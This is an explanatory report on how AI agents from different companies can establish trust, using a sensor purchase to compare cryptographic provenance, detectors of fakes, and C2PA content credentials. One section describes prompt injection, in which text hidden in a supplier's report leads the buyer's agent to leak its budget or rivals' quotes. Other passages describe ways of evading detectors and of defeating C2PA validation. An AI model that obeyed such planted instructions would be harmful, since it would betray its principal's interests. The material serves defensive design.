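# Proving authenticity instead of detecting fakes for trust between AI agents

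## What two AI agents need to know about each other

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that takes actions and exchanges messages to carry out a task. The person or organisation that runs an agent is its operator, and the one it acts for is its principal. A company that runs its own purchasing agent is both, but a company that rents one from a software vendor is only the principal. When agents from different companies deal with each other directly, someone has to decide whether to act on each message, file or request that arrives. Security engineers call that decision-maker the relying party. The relying party can look for signs that what it received is fake or harmful, or ask for proof of where it came from.

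### A purchase between strangers

For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent might ask several suppliers for offers on 500 pressure sensors. One supplier's agent replies with a price of $48,193, a photo of the product, and an inspection report with passing results for the batch. The two agents have never dealt with each other. If the purchasing agent accepts the offer, it pays a deposit, and no person looks at the exchange until the goods are due.

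Parts of this already happen. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that agents negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. In a December 2025 Anthropic experiment, described in *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold in a small marketplace on behalf of 69 employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and no human stepped in once trading had begun. But all of those agents ran on Anthropic's own Claude models inside one company's chat system, so nobody had to wonder who was behind the other agent.

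*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may own all the agents and so know where each came from. Several organisations may share rules and a mediator. Or agents may meet on the open internet under no common authority, where trust is "verified or absent". Most companies consulted for the study in mid-2026 were at an early stage with multi-agent systems, and they had rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. The sensor purchase falls into the open-internet category, where the buyer can assume the least.

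### The separate questions

The question "Can I trust this?" is too broad for the buyer's agent to answer. It breaks down into at least six narrower questions, and answering one rarely helps answer another.

| Question | What could go wrong in the purchase | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file unaltered, and who made it? | Someone edits a failed test out of the inspection report | A signature by whoever made the file |
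| Which model wrote the message? | A hosting company runs a cheaper model than the one it advertises | Evidence from the machine, or tests of the answers |
| Who runs the agent? | A fraudster sets up an agent under the supplier's name | A certificate that names the operator |
| Who authorised it? | The supplier's real agent offers a discount that nobody allowed it to give | A signed grant of authority from the principal |
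| Is the content true? | The report describes an inspection that never took place | An independent check of the facts |
| Will the agent behave? | It takes the deposit and passes the buyer's budget on to a rival | Limits on what it can do, and recourse afterwards |

The middle rows are easy to confuse. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) separates the model (the trained artifact), the agent (a configured deployment of that model), the running process, and the authority that a principal has delegated to it, and warns that conflating these leads to mismatched solutions. Thousands of processes can run the same configuration, and any number of operators can use the same model. In the sensor purchase, the buyer and supplier might well use the same model, so the buyer couldn't tell from the model's name whose interests the other agent serves.

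The model an agent runs on can still affect the price it negotiates. In Anthropic's marketplace, a seller with the company's stronger model got $2.68 more on average for the same item than one with its smallest model, and a buyer with the stronger model paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People rated the fairness of their deals almost identically whichever model had represented them. If a vendor quietly ran a manufacturer's purchasing agent on a smaller model, the manufacturer would probably pay more and not notice.

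Honesty on both sides isn't enough either. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes an attack in which someone on the channel between two agents alters, drops or reorders their messages without compromising either agent. For example, the attacker could change a fair offer from the supplier's agent before it reaches the buyer's agent.

### Detection and provenance

Detection means judging whether something is fake or harmful from its content or behaviour. A detector might search the product photo for traces that image generators leave, or the offer for wording typical of scams. Anything it does not flag is accepted. Provenance means checkable information about where something came from and what was done to it. A buyer's agent that relies on provenance asks for proof of origin and withholds trust until it arrives, however good the photo looks.

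The default determines who bears the loss from a mistake. A detector can wrongly flag something genuine or miss a forgery, and when it misses one, the buyer loses its deposit. When a provenance check turns away an honest supplier that has no credentials, the supplier loses a sale and the buyer may lose its best price. Computer security has faced this choice before. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field moved from anti-malware tools, which react after the fact, to "default-deny" and "zero-trust" designs, which give a program or connection no access until it has shown a right to it.

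Between agents, whether AI made something is usually the wrong question, though public debate about fakes tends to focus on it, because the answer is nearly always yes. A model wrote the price offer, and other models may have removed the background from the product photo and drafted the inspection report from an engineer's readings. None of that makes the sensors worse. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI-generated content can be trustworthy and that a real image can mislead when taken out of context. A genuine photograph of last year's better sensor would pass any test for AI generation and still deceive the buyer. The paper calls for systems that can verify who created content, why, and under whose authority. It does matter whether a camera or a generator produced an image when the image is supposed to be evidence,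 for example of cracks in a housing, but that is also a question about origin.

The argument for provenance gets stronger as forgers improve. A detector relies on differences between fake and genuine content, and better generators shrink those differences. A check on origin doesn't depend on how convincing the photo is, so a better image generator doesn't help the forger pass it. Provenance helps much less when the real supplier is dishonest, and the buyer must then go back to judging content and conduct. It also puts privacy at risk, since, as Marchal and colleagues concede, records of who made what can be used for surveillance.

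### Hashes, keys and signatures

Most proofs of origin rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits whether the input is a one-line offer or a long report, and changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different hash. The US government's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (NIST, 2023) requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or to find two different inputs that produce the same hash.

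A hash alone does not protect the offer in transit, because whoever alters the price can compute a new hash to match. The supplier therefore adds a digital signature that only it can produce. It has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to anyone who asks. To sign the offer, its agent hashes the text and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits the text and was made with the private key.

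Anybody can make a key pair, so a valid signature doesn't prove who signed a message unless something ties the key to its owner. NIST gives the example of a person who signs a message with a valid key and claims that the signer was the President of the United States. The signature verifies even though the claim is false.

A certificate is a statement that a public key belongs to a named party, signed by a certification authority, an organisation that checks identities before it signs. A careful authority also makes the applicant prove that it holds the matching private key. Otherwise, according to the standard, a dishonest applicant could register someone else's public key under its own name and then claim the messages that the other party had signed.

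The buyer also has to check the authority's signature, using the authority's own public key. Another certificate may tie that key to the authority, forming a certificate chain. In the example, one certificate ties a key to the supplier, and a second, signed by a root authority, ties the issuing authority's key to that authority. The root authority's public key was in the buyer's software from the start. The chain ends at this key, called the root of trust, which the buyer has to accept without further proof. If the root authority is careless or corrupt, every check below it can succeed without proving who holds the supplier's key.

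### Checking the price offer

Suppose a supplier's agent signed an offer in March, when sensors were cheaper or the supplier used a different bank account. The signature stays valid, so someone who kept a copy of the offer could send it again in June. To prevent this, the buyer's agent puts a nonce, a random number it has never used before, into its request, and the supplier's agent must include that number in the text it signs. An old offer contains an old nonce, and replacing it with the new one would invalidate the signature.

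The signature also needs to cover the contents of the photo and the report. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a widely used standard for such exchanges, a message can consist of text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the project. If the report arrives only as a web address, a signature on the message covers the address but not the file behind it, so the supplier could later replace the file. The supplier can fix this by writing the hashes of both files into the offer before signing it.

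When the signed offer arrives, the buyer's agent works through these steps:

1. It follows the certificate chain from the supplier's key up to a root that it already holds, and confirms that every certificate is in date and that no issuer has revoked one.
2. It puts the offer into a standard form and hashes it. An extra space or a different order of fields would otherwise change the hash and make an honest offer fail. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, describes the same routine for the cards in which A2A agents describe themselves.
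3. It uses the supplier's public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.
4. It compares the nonce in the offer with the one it sent.
5. It hashes the photo and the report and compares the results with the hashes in the offer.

This example of the third step uses small numbers. RSA, one of the signature methods in the NIST standard, has a public key made of two numbers, here *n* = 55 and *e* = 3, and a private number, here *d* = 27. The toy hash is the remainder when the price is divided by 55. For $48,193, the remainder is 13, since 48,193 = 876 × 55 + 13.

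To sign, the supplier's agent raises 13 to the power 27 and divides the result by 55. The remainder, 7, is the signature. To check it, the buyer's agent raises 7 to the power 3, which gives 343, and divides that by 55. The remainder is 13, which matches the hash of the price, so the signature is valid.

Now someone on the channel changes one digit, and the offer reads $49,193. The buyer's agent hashes the new price and gets 23, but the signature still gives 13, so the agent rejects the offer. The mismatch shows that this is not the text the supplier signed, but not which digit changed or who changed it.

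The numbers 3 and 27 undo each other because 55 is 5 × 11. Anyone who can split *n* into its two prime factors can work out the private number from the public key, and 55 is easy to split. The old signature would also pass for a price of $48,248, which leaves the same remainder, 13. A forger could also try every number below 55 and find that 12 is a valid signature for $49,193. Real systems use a proper hash function, add padding to the hash before signing, and choose an *n* of more than 600 digits, which no publicly known method can factor on an ordinary computer.

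The qualifier "publicly known" now matters. NIST had already warned in its 2023 standard that the standard's algorithms would not withstand a large quantum computer. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that a Claude model had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to survive quantum computers, though no production system was affected. Then on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that "protects the internet". *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the companies did not specify which cryptography, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. They will keep their methods private and switch their own systems by mid-2027, according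 to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). It is not publicly known whether signatures are at risk. A break in 2029 would matter little for a price offer that the buyer checks today and settles next week. But someone may need an inspection report as evidence in ten years, and by then a forger might be able to make a backdated one.

### What a valid signature proves

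A signature shows who vouches for a statement and that the statement has not changed since it was signed, but not that the statement is true. If the supplier's agent signs a report of an inspection that never took place, all five steps still succeed.

A signature still gives the buyer evidence against a supplier that signs a false report. NIST lists non-repudiation among the purposes of a signature, meaning that the recipient can use it to show a third party, such as a court, that the signer did sign. This gives a supplier a reason not to sign false reports, at least if it has assets and expects to stay in business.

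After verifying a signature, an agent still has to decide whether to trust the signer. Ghumare notes that the A2A specification separates these steps: first verify the signature, then decide whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. Otsuka and colleagues add that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. For example, an agent that follows hostile instructions hidden in its input still signs with the same key.

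The buyer's agent should check who signed the inspection report, because the arithmetic for verifying a signature is the same whoever signed. If only the supplier signed, the buyer has just the supplier's word that its own sensors are good. A signature from an independent laboratory, with a certificate in the laboratory's own name, gives the buyer the word of someone who gains less from a pass.

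## How detectors of fakes work, and how often they fail

If an offer arrives unsigned, the buyer's agent can still run the text, photo and inspection report through a detector, a program trained on labelled examples to tell fakes from genuine material. How far the agent should rely on the result depends on the detector's error rates, how common forgeries are, and how often a forger can try.

### From a photo to a verdict

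To train an image detector, developers collect thousands of images that they know to be either real or generated, and adjust the detector's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels as closely as possible. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, describe a small detector of this kind. It first computes versions of the photo that suppress the subject and bring out fine detail. It makes one by subtracting from each pixel the average of the pixels around it, and another by shrinking the photo to half its size, enlarging it again and keeping only the difference from the original. A neural network then measures how strong and how uneven these leftovers are, while a separate branch measures how much of the image consists of coarse or fine repeating patterns. The detector combines these measurements into a score between 0 and 1, and labels the image "generated" if the score is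 above 0.5.

The value 0.5 is a threshold that whoever runs the detector can change. A false positive is a genuine item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a fake that it lets through. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would produce fewer false positives but more false negatives. Reducing both requires a detector that better separates genuine items from fakes.

Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?* that a score like 0.98 may be only a model's raw output rescaled to look like a percentage, so it does not mean that the photo is 98% likely to be fake. To get a real probability, the buyer also has to know how common fakes are among the items it receives.

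### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a purchasing agent receives 10,000 messages, of which 1% are forgeries. Its detector catches 95% of the forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Genuine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are correct. An agent that rejected every flagged offer would turn away about five honest suppliers for each forger. The detector is wrong about only 5% of each group, but the genuine group is 99 times larger, so false alarms far outnumber correct ones.

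Schnell works through the same figures for student essays, then changes the share of fakes to half. The same detector now gives 4,750 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms are right. A vendor that tests its product on an equal mix of real and fake items can therefore report an impressive figure that doesn't apply to a buyer who rarely receives forgeries. If 1% of messages are forgeries, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be right.

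### Trying again until one gets through

The detector in the example misses 5% of forgeries, and a forger can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. After 45 attempts, it is about 90%. A person might give up long before that, but a program can generate and send 45 offers at almost no cost.

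Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the buyer or the forger. An identical copy gets an identical score, and slightly altered versions of one photo may all carry the trace that exposed the first. But a forger who learns from each rejection does better than chance. If the detector reveals its scores, the forger can change the photo a little, keep whatever lowers the score, and repeat. With a publicly available detector, the forger can do this on its own computer and send the buyer only the version that passes. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found that five queries were enough to fool most of the text detectors in one set of their tests, though the text came from models that are now very old.

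*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), recommends giving only trusted partners access to a detector, limiting how often they can query it, and returning the verdict without the score. In Microsoft's experiments, training the detector on attack images cut the success rate of attackers who could see only its outputs from 41% to 2%. However, a buyer's agent still gives a forger some information when it rejects an offer, and limiting attempts per sender works only if the forger can't come back under a new name.

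### Is there a limit that no detector can beat?

In 2023 two groups at the University of Maryland disagreed about whether detecting machine-written text would remain possible. Their argument rests on total variation distance, or TV. Each possible text has some probability of being written by a human and some probability of being written by a model. TV is half the sum, over all texts, of the absolute differences between those two probabilities. It is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

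The share of fakes a detector catches can exceed the share of genuine texts it flags by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of genuine and fake texts. If TV is 0.2 and the user tolerates 5% false positives, no detector can catch more than 25% of the fakes.

To compare detectors across all thresholds, researchers plot the share of fakes caught against the false positive rate and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Sadasivan and colleagues proved that for any detector

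AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The formula follows from the limit on the catch rate. The plot is a square with sides of length 1. The best possible curve starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches the top, and then stays there. The area above it is a triangle in the upper left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the area below it is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same formula rearranged. For TV = 0.2, the area below the curve is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68, which is far too low to justify accusing anyone.

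Sadasivan and colleagues argued that better models would write more like humans, so the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text would shrink and detection would get harder. As evidence, they estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that it fell as the model grew.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but pointed out that it applies to a single text. If the detector can examine many independent texts from one source, the distance between the two possible collections grows towards 1, as long as the sources differ at all. The number of texts it needs is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text, so halving that distance quadruples the number.

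Detection improves with more text because small statistical differences add up. Suppose a stylistic quirk appears in 60% of machine texts and 50% of human ones, which makes the total variation (TV) 0.1 if nothing else distinguishes them. One text gives almost no evidence of its source. In 100 texts from the same source, the quirk should appear about 60 times if they are machine-written and about 50 times if they are human, and a cut-off at 55 gives the right answer about 84% of the time. With 400 texts, accuracy rises to about 98%. In one of the group's experiments, judging two texts together instead of one raised a simple detector's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered detection by about 15%, though longer passages still helped.

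Schnell notes that the two results are compatible, because one describes what happens as the sources become more alike and the other describes how much of the remaining difference more evidence can reveal. A marketplace that holds thousands of messages from one account has the evidence that Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind, but a buyer with a single offer from a stranger does not. The bound applies to any two sources, not only humans and machines, so a forger who copies a real supplier's offer and changes only the bank account leaves very little for a detector to find.

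Later work has mostly made the single-text case look worse. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) drops the assumption that there is one human style. Suppose that 10% of students write so much like a model that the distance between their writing and the model's is only 0.05. A detector that catches 80% of machine text must then flag at least 75% of those students for honest work, or 7.5% of all students. Garland chose the numbers for illustration, but the same reasoning applies to suppliers, some of whom write from templates or in a second language. By contrast, *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) presents a detector with statistical guarantees on its errors, but these hold mainly when the tester has access to the model that wrote the text, which a buyer dealing with a stranger's agent usually lacks.

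Schnell suggests changing the experiment instead. A tester who can ask questions, choosing each one based on the last answer, may be able to make the two sources easier to distinguish. The nonce in a signed offer is an extreme case of such a question. The holder of the private key can always answer it correctly and a forger almost never can, so the two sources' answers hardly overlap.

### How detectors do on current fakes

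The most favourable recent estimate comes from Microsoft, where Young and colleagues "speculate" that the company's own image and video detectors could be about 95% accurate if the file comes from a known generator and nobody has altered it to fool the detector. They also cite much weaker results. In a 2025 study, off-the-shelf image detectors had a precision below 70% on hard test sets, meaning that more than three in ten alarms were false. In research on sophisticated attacks, some detectors caught fewer than 70% of deepfakes, and in some cases fewer than 30%.

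Newer benchmarks show that detectors work much better on generators they were trained on. Ding and colleagues assembled 253,200 images, half of them real and half from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026. They tested 15 published detectors without retraining them, and most scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Several flagged almost nothing as fake, including three that caught at most 0.2% of the fakes. Retraining on a sample of the new images helped a lot, and the best detector reached 88.5%. But it scored only about 70% on two other collections of recent images.

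The same detector can do very well on images from one generator and poorly on images from another. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), the detector B-Free scores 98.9% on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early generator, and 72.1% on those from GPT-Image-2. Detectors also do worse on newer images outside the laboratory. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) covers 10,866 AI images that users flagged in Community Notes, a crowd-sourced fact-checking system, between 2023 and 2025. Six detection systems caught a smaller share of these images each year, while their false alarms stayed roughly constant.

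The fakes in these tests are mostly images generated from scratch, but a forger hiding a failed inspection may need to change only a small part of a real photo. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for some claim, and 638 genuine photographs. One of the fakes resembles the sensor purchase. Somebody had edited two parked vehicles out of a photo and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems tested both accepted the original and rejected the edited version.

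Across the whole collection, the ten specialised image detectors averaged 58% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photos accepted. General-purpose AI models did better, at 73%. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 79%, catching 60% of the fakes and flagging 1.6% of the real photos. At least three quarters of the systems missed the same 37% of the fakes, so running several detectors together would help less than if they missed different ones.

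For these averages, Yu and colleagues cropped each picture out of any surrounding post. When the general-purpose models were given the whole post, including its caption and sometimes a visible watermark from the generator, their detection rate on the 126 fakes that came from posts rose by about 13 percentage points. The models could also use information about public events. A model checking a photo of one supplier's sensors would have neither a surrounding post nor public information to use.

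Evading detectors also doesn't take much skill. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turned advice from public forums, code repositories and photography tutorials into 156 image-processing tools. They tested the tools on six leading detectors without tuning any of them against a detector. The strongest tool for each detector succeeded between 25% and 100% of the time, depending on the detector.

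Young and colleagues give no accuracy figure for audio detection, which they call difficult because voices, languages, recording quality and compression vary so much. Some checks are also slow. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for the faint hum of the electricity grid in a recording and needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. That is fast enough for a recorded voice message but too slow for a safety device that must react within milliseconds.

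The best-known results on text come from experiments with models that have long been replaced. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell recounts, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the detectors flagged only 12%, so machine help made the essays look more human. Another group built detectors for one standardised exam that separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly. Neither experiment tested whether a text came from the party it names, which is what a buyer's agent needs to know.

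### Trusting a good detector too much

A more accurate detector doesn't always leave its user safer. Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so they are most likely to believe its remaining errors, and the fakes it misses can do the most damage.

Suppose a manufacturer's detector misses 40 out of 100 forgeries. The staff know the detector is weak, so they call every new supplier before paying, and the calls expose 36 of the 40. The manufacturer then buys a detector that misses only five out of 100 and, reassured, stops making the calls. It now pays five forgers instead of four, even though the new detector misses one-eighth as many forgeries.

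Among agents, a check could be dropped without anyone deciding to drop it. If one agent runs a photo through a detector and passes it on marked "checked", the next agent receives the verdict without the detector's error rate or the conditions under which it was tested.

Young and colleagues describe an attack that uses a detector's correct verdict to cast doubt on a real photo. The attacker feeds the photo to an image generator, gets back a close imitation, and runs the imitation through a detector, which correctly identifies it as synthetic. The attacker then presents that result as evidence against the original. A supplier could do this to a buyer's genuine photo of cracked housings. A more accurate detector would not help the buyer, because the verdict on the imitation was already correct. The buyer would be better off with a signature on the original file.

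### Detecting hidden instructions

A message can be harmful without being fake. An inspection report might contain an instruction for the buyer's agent to reveal its budget or forward the other suppliers' quotes. In this attack, called prompt injection, text placed in an agent's input makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. According to Hatami and colleagues, studies of multi-agent systems have shown that messages from other agents can trigger unsafe actions in this way.

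Detectors for such text work like those for images. A classifier scores each message before the agent reads it, and the system blocks anything above a threshold. The arithmetic of base rates and repeated attempts applies here too, and an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The words alone also may not reveal whether an instruction is malicious, a problem that image detectors don't face. "Send the deposit to the account below" is a normal line in an invoice, but it is an attack if an outsider put it there. To tell which it is, the agent needs to know who wrote the line and whether that party had the right to give the instruction.

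Hatami and colleagues conclude that detectors should not make the final decision in systems that control physical equipment. A false alarm can also do harm, since it may stop a process that has to keep running.

### What detection is good for

Detection needs no cooperation from the sender. A forger won't sign an offer in its own name, and an image made with an open-source generator on a private computer may carry no record of its origin. Young and colleagues therefore regard detectors as a last resort when other safeguards have failed, and as the main defence against people who misuse open-source or custom-built models. If a sender refuses to sign, the buyer can only examine the content and the sender's behaviour, and draw conclusions from the refusal itself. Detection can also be used on signed messages, because a validly signed report can still contain a doctored photo.

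A detector whose alarms are mostly false can still save a lot of work if an alarm leads to a check instead of a rejection. In the table above, a flagged message has a 16% chance of being forged, compared with 1% for all messages. If each check is a $20 phone call to the supplier, checking all 10,000 messages would cost $200,000. Checking only the 590 flagged ones would cost $11,800 and could expose 95 of the 100 forgeries, at about $124 each. By comparison, a 10% deposit on the sensor order would be more than $4,800.

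That calculation assumes a detector that catches 95% of forgeries. With the error rates of the best model in Yu and colleagues' test, the buyer would make about 215 calls and expose at most 60 forgeries, and the other 40 would pass without an alarm.

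## Content credentials: signed histories for images, audio, video and documents

The buyer's agent can ask for the product photo's signed history instead of searching the photo for traces of a generator. The leading format for these histories is called content credentials. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. C2PA released version 2.4 of the format in April 2026. According to its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), the format works for common image, video and audio files and for PDF and Office documents, so the supplier could attach credentials to the inspection report as well as the photo.

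### From the camera to the offer

Suppose the supplier's photographer uses a camera that supports C2PA. For each picture, the camera writes a manifest, a signed record that it stores inside the image file. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, gives the manifest three parts:

- Assertions are single statements about the file, for example that a certain model of camera created it. One assertion, the hard binding, contains a hash of the image data.
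- The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each.
- The claim signature is the camera's digital signature on the claim.

If a forger repaints one of the sensors, the image no longer matches the hash in the hard binding. If the forger replaces that hash, the hard binding assertion no longer matches the claim. A new claim would need a new signature, and the forger doesn't have the camera's private key.

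The signer can also add a time stamp by sending a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that signs the hash together with the current time. The time stamp shows that the signature already existed at that moment, so a validator can still accept it after the camera's certificate has expired. C2PA intends credentials to remain checkable indefinitely, but some have already stopped working, partly because certificates expired. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes an image from an Arizona government pilot that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file had not changed.

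Next, the supplier's marketing department removes the background with an AI editing tool. The tool keeps the camera's manifest and adds a second one, which begins with an action called "opened". This action identifies the camera's photo as the parent of the new file and references the parent's manifest by its hash. The new manifest then lists the edit, and has its own signature and a hard binding for the new image. If a designer later places the photo in a catalogue page, the page's manifest lists it as one of several ingredients, each with its own history.

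The camera's hard binding is a hash of the original image, so the buyer can't check it with only the edited file. C2PA therefore has the editing tool validate the original on opening it and record the result in the new manifest. The buyer's agent can rely on that result, or ask the supplier for the original photo and check the hash itself. The history can also have gaps. If someone crops the photo in a program that doesn't support C2PA, no manifest mentions the crop, and whoever signs the file next implicitly vouches for the crop.

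### What a validator checks

A validator is a program that reads and tests manifests. For the edited photo, it works through these steps:

1. It looks for the manifests, first inside the file and then at any web address that the file gives for them. The last one in the set is the active manifest, which describes the file in its present form.
2. It finds the claim in the active manifest, and rejects the manifest if there is no claim, more than one, or an incomplete one.
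3. It looks for a valid time stamp, which tells it when the certificate had to be in date. It then follows the certificate chain from the signer's key to an authority on its trust list, the list of roots that it accepts.
4. It tests the claim signature with the signer's public key.
5. It may check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, for example because someone stole the key. C2PA leaves this step optional.
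6. It hashes every assertion and compares the results with the claim. It rejects the manifest if an assertion has changed or is missing, or if there is an extra one that the claim doesn't list.
7. It goes through the manifests of the ingredients, and of their ingredients, back to the camera.
8. It hashes the photo and compares the result with the hard binding in the active manifest.

C2PA's deployment guidance distinguishes two good results. "Valid" means that nobody has altered the file or its credentials since signing, and "trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. The buyer's agent should require "trusted", because anyone can issue themselves a certificate and use it to produce a valid manifest.

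Even a trusted manifest usually doesn't identify the supplier. The certificate belongs to the camera or the editing software, and C2PA deliberately keeps the identity of people and organisations out of the core specification. A fraudster could download a competitor's product photo, credentials included, and send it with an offer, and all eight steps would succeed. The credentials show how the photo was produced. To see who is presenting it, the buyer can check the signed offer, which contains the photo's hash.

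### Who gets a signing certificate

C2PA's trust list of certification authorities is open to any organisation that runs one and meets the requirements in C2PA's certificate policy. To get a certificate from a listed authority, the maker of a camera or editing tool must put the product through C2PA's conformance programme, which checks the product's security and whether it uses the format correctly. C2PA may also require evidence from the product's hardware when the product applies for the certificate. The programme started in June 2025. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

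Young and colleagues consider cloud services the safest place for a product to sign, because professional administrators protect both the keys and the software that writes the manifests. The owner of an ordinary PC can replace or alter that software. The PC's hardware may stop the owner from copying the key, but it does little to stop another program from using it. Phones are better protected than PCs because Android and iOS can shield the signing program from the owner and report whether it has been modified.

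Since version 2.3, signing certificates have therefore carried a security level. When Young and colleagues wrote, C2PA had not decided how to show these levels to the public, but a buyer's agent can read the level from the certificate and set its own minimum. The agent might accept a low level for a catalogue photo and require a higher one for a photo of test equipment.

The listing gives limited assurance. C2PA describes it as an independent sign that a product follows the standard. Golaszewski and colleagues examined version 0.1 of the programme and found that it certified products without technical review, relying largely on the companies' own reports. They also found that certified validators sometimes disagreed about the same image.

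### The camera that signed a fake

In 2025, Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image. The camera itself produced the signature, so Horshack didn't have to break the cryptography. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate. When Golaszewski and colleagues later examined the image, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another certified validator reported it as invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

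Only the fifth step above was designed to catch such an image, and C2PA made it optional for privacy reasons. A validator checks revocation by asking the issuer about a single certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), so the issuer can learn that someone is looking at a file from that signer. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a list of all revoked certificates and searching it locally protects privacy better, but C2PA forbids such lists.

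C2PA also lets the signer fetch proof that its certificate is in good standing and store it in the manifest. A validator then needs no online query when somebody views the file, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which maintains open-source tools for the format. But because the proof dates from the signing, it can't reveal a theft or design flaw discovered later, as a fresh query could. When a deposit of several thousand dollars is at stake, the buyer's agent should make the query anyway, and refuse the photo if it gets no answer.

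Golaszewski and colleagues could replace a time stamp without any validator noticing, because the time stamp covers the signature but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time stamp. In the sensor purchase, a supplier might take last year's photo of a better sensor, remove the time stamp and obtain a new one today. The photo would then look recent in a validator that displays the new time stamp's date.

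A signer can also exclude parts of a file from the hard binding, so that someone can later remove private details without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro put a photo's location in such an excluded part. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location, and a certified validator displayed the false one without a warning. An agent checking whether a photo comes from the supplier's factory should therefore confirm that the hash covers the location. The phone and version 2.3 of the specification incorporated some of the group's suggested changes, but version 2.4 addressed none of the group's other concerns.

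### What the record says about AI use

A manifest can record much more than "made with AI". C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) explains how version 2.4 does this. A field called the digital source type gives the basic classification. It has separate values for files created entirely by a model, existing material altered or enhanced by a model, composites with at least one element from generative AI, and human edits. For the product photo, the background-removal tool would enter the value for material altered or enhanced by a model.

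The tool can also record where it made the change. In one of C2PA's examples, an AI tool removes a tree from a photo and records the position and size of the affected rectangle. The manifest can give the start and end of an altered passage in audio, or identify the affected paragraphs in a PDF. The inspection report's manifest could show that a model wrote the summary but did not change the measurements.

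A separate assertion describes the model. It must give the model's type, and it can add the name and how closely a person supervised the work. Tools can also store the prompt, the reference images and the random seed. All of this is the signing tool's own statement, not evidence from the machine that ran the model.

A signer can also leave out the fact that AI generated an image. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with the image model Stable Diffusion XL and embedded an invisible watermark that software can read in each one. They then signed the images with a manifest that described only an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and omitted the digital source type. The manifests passed the cryptographic checks, even though the watermarks still identified the images as AI-generated.

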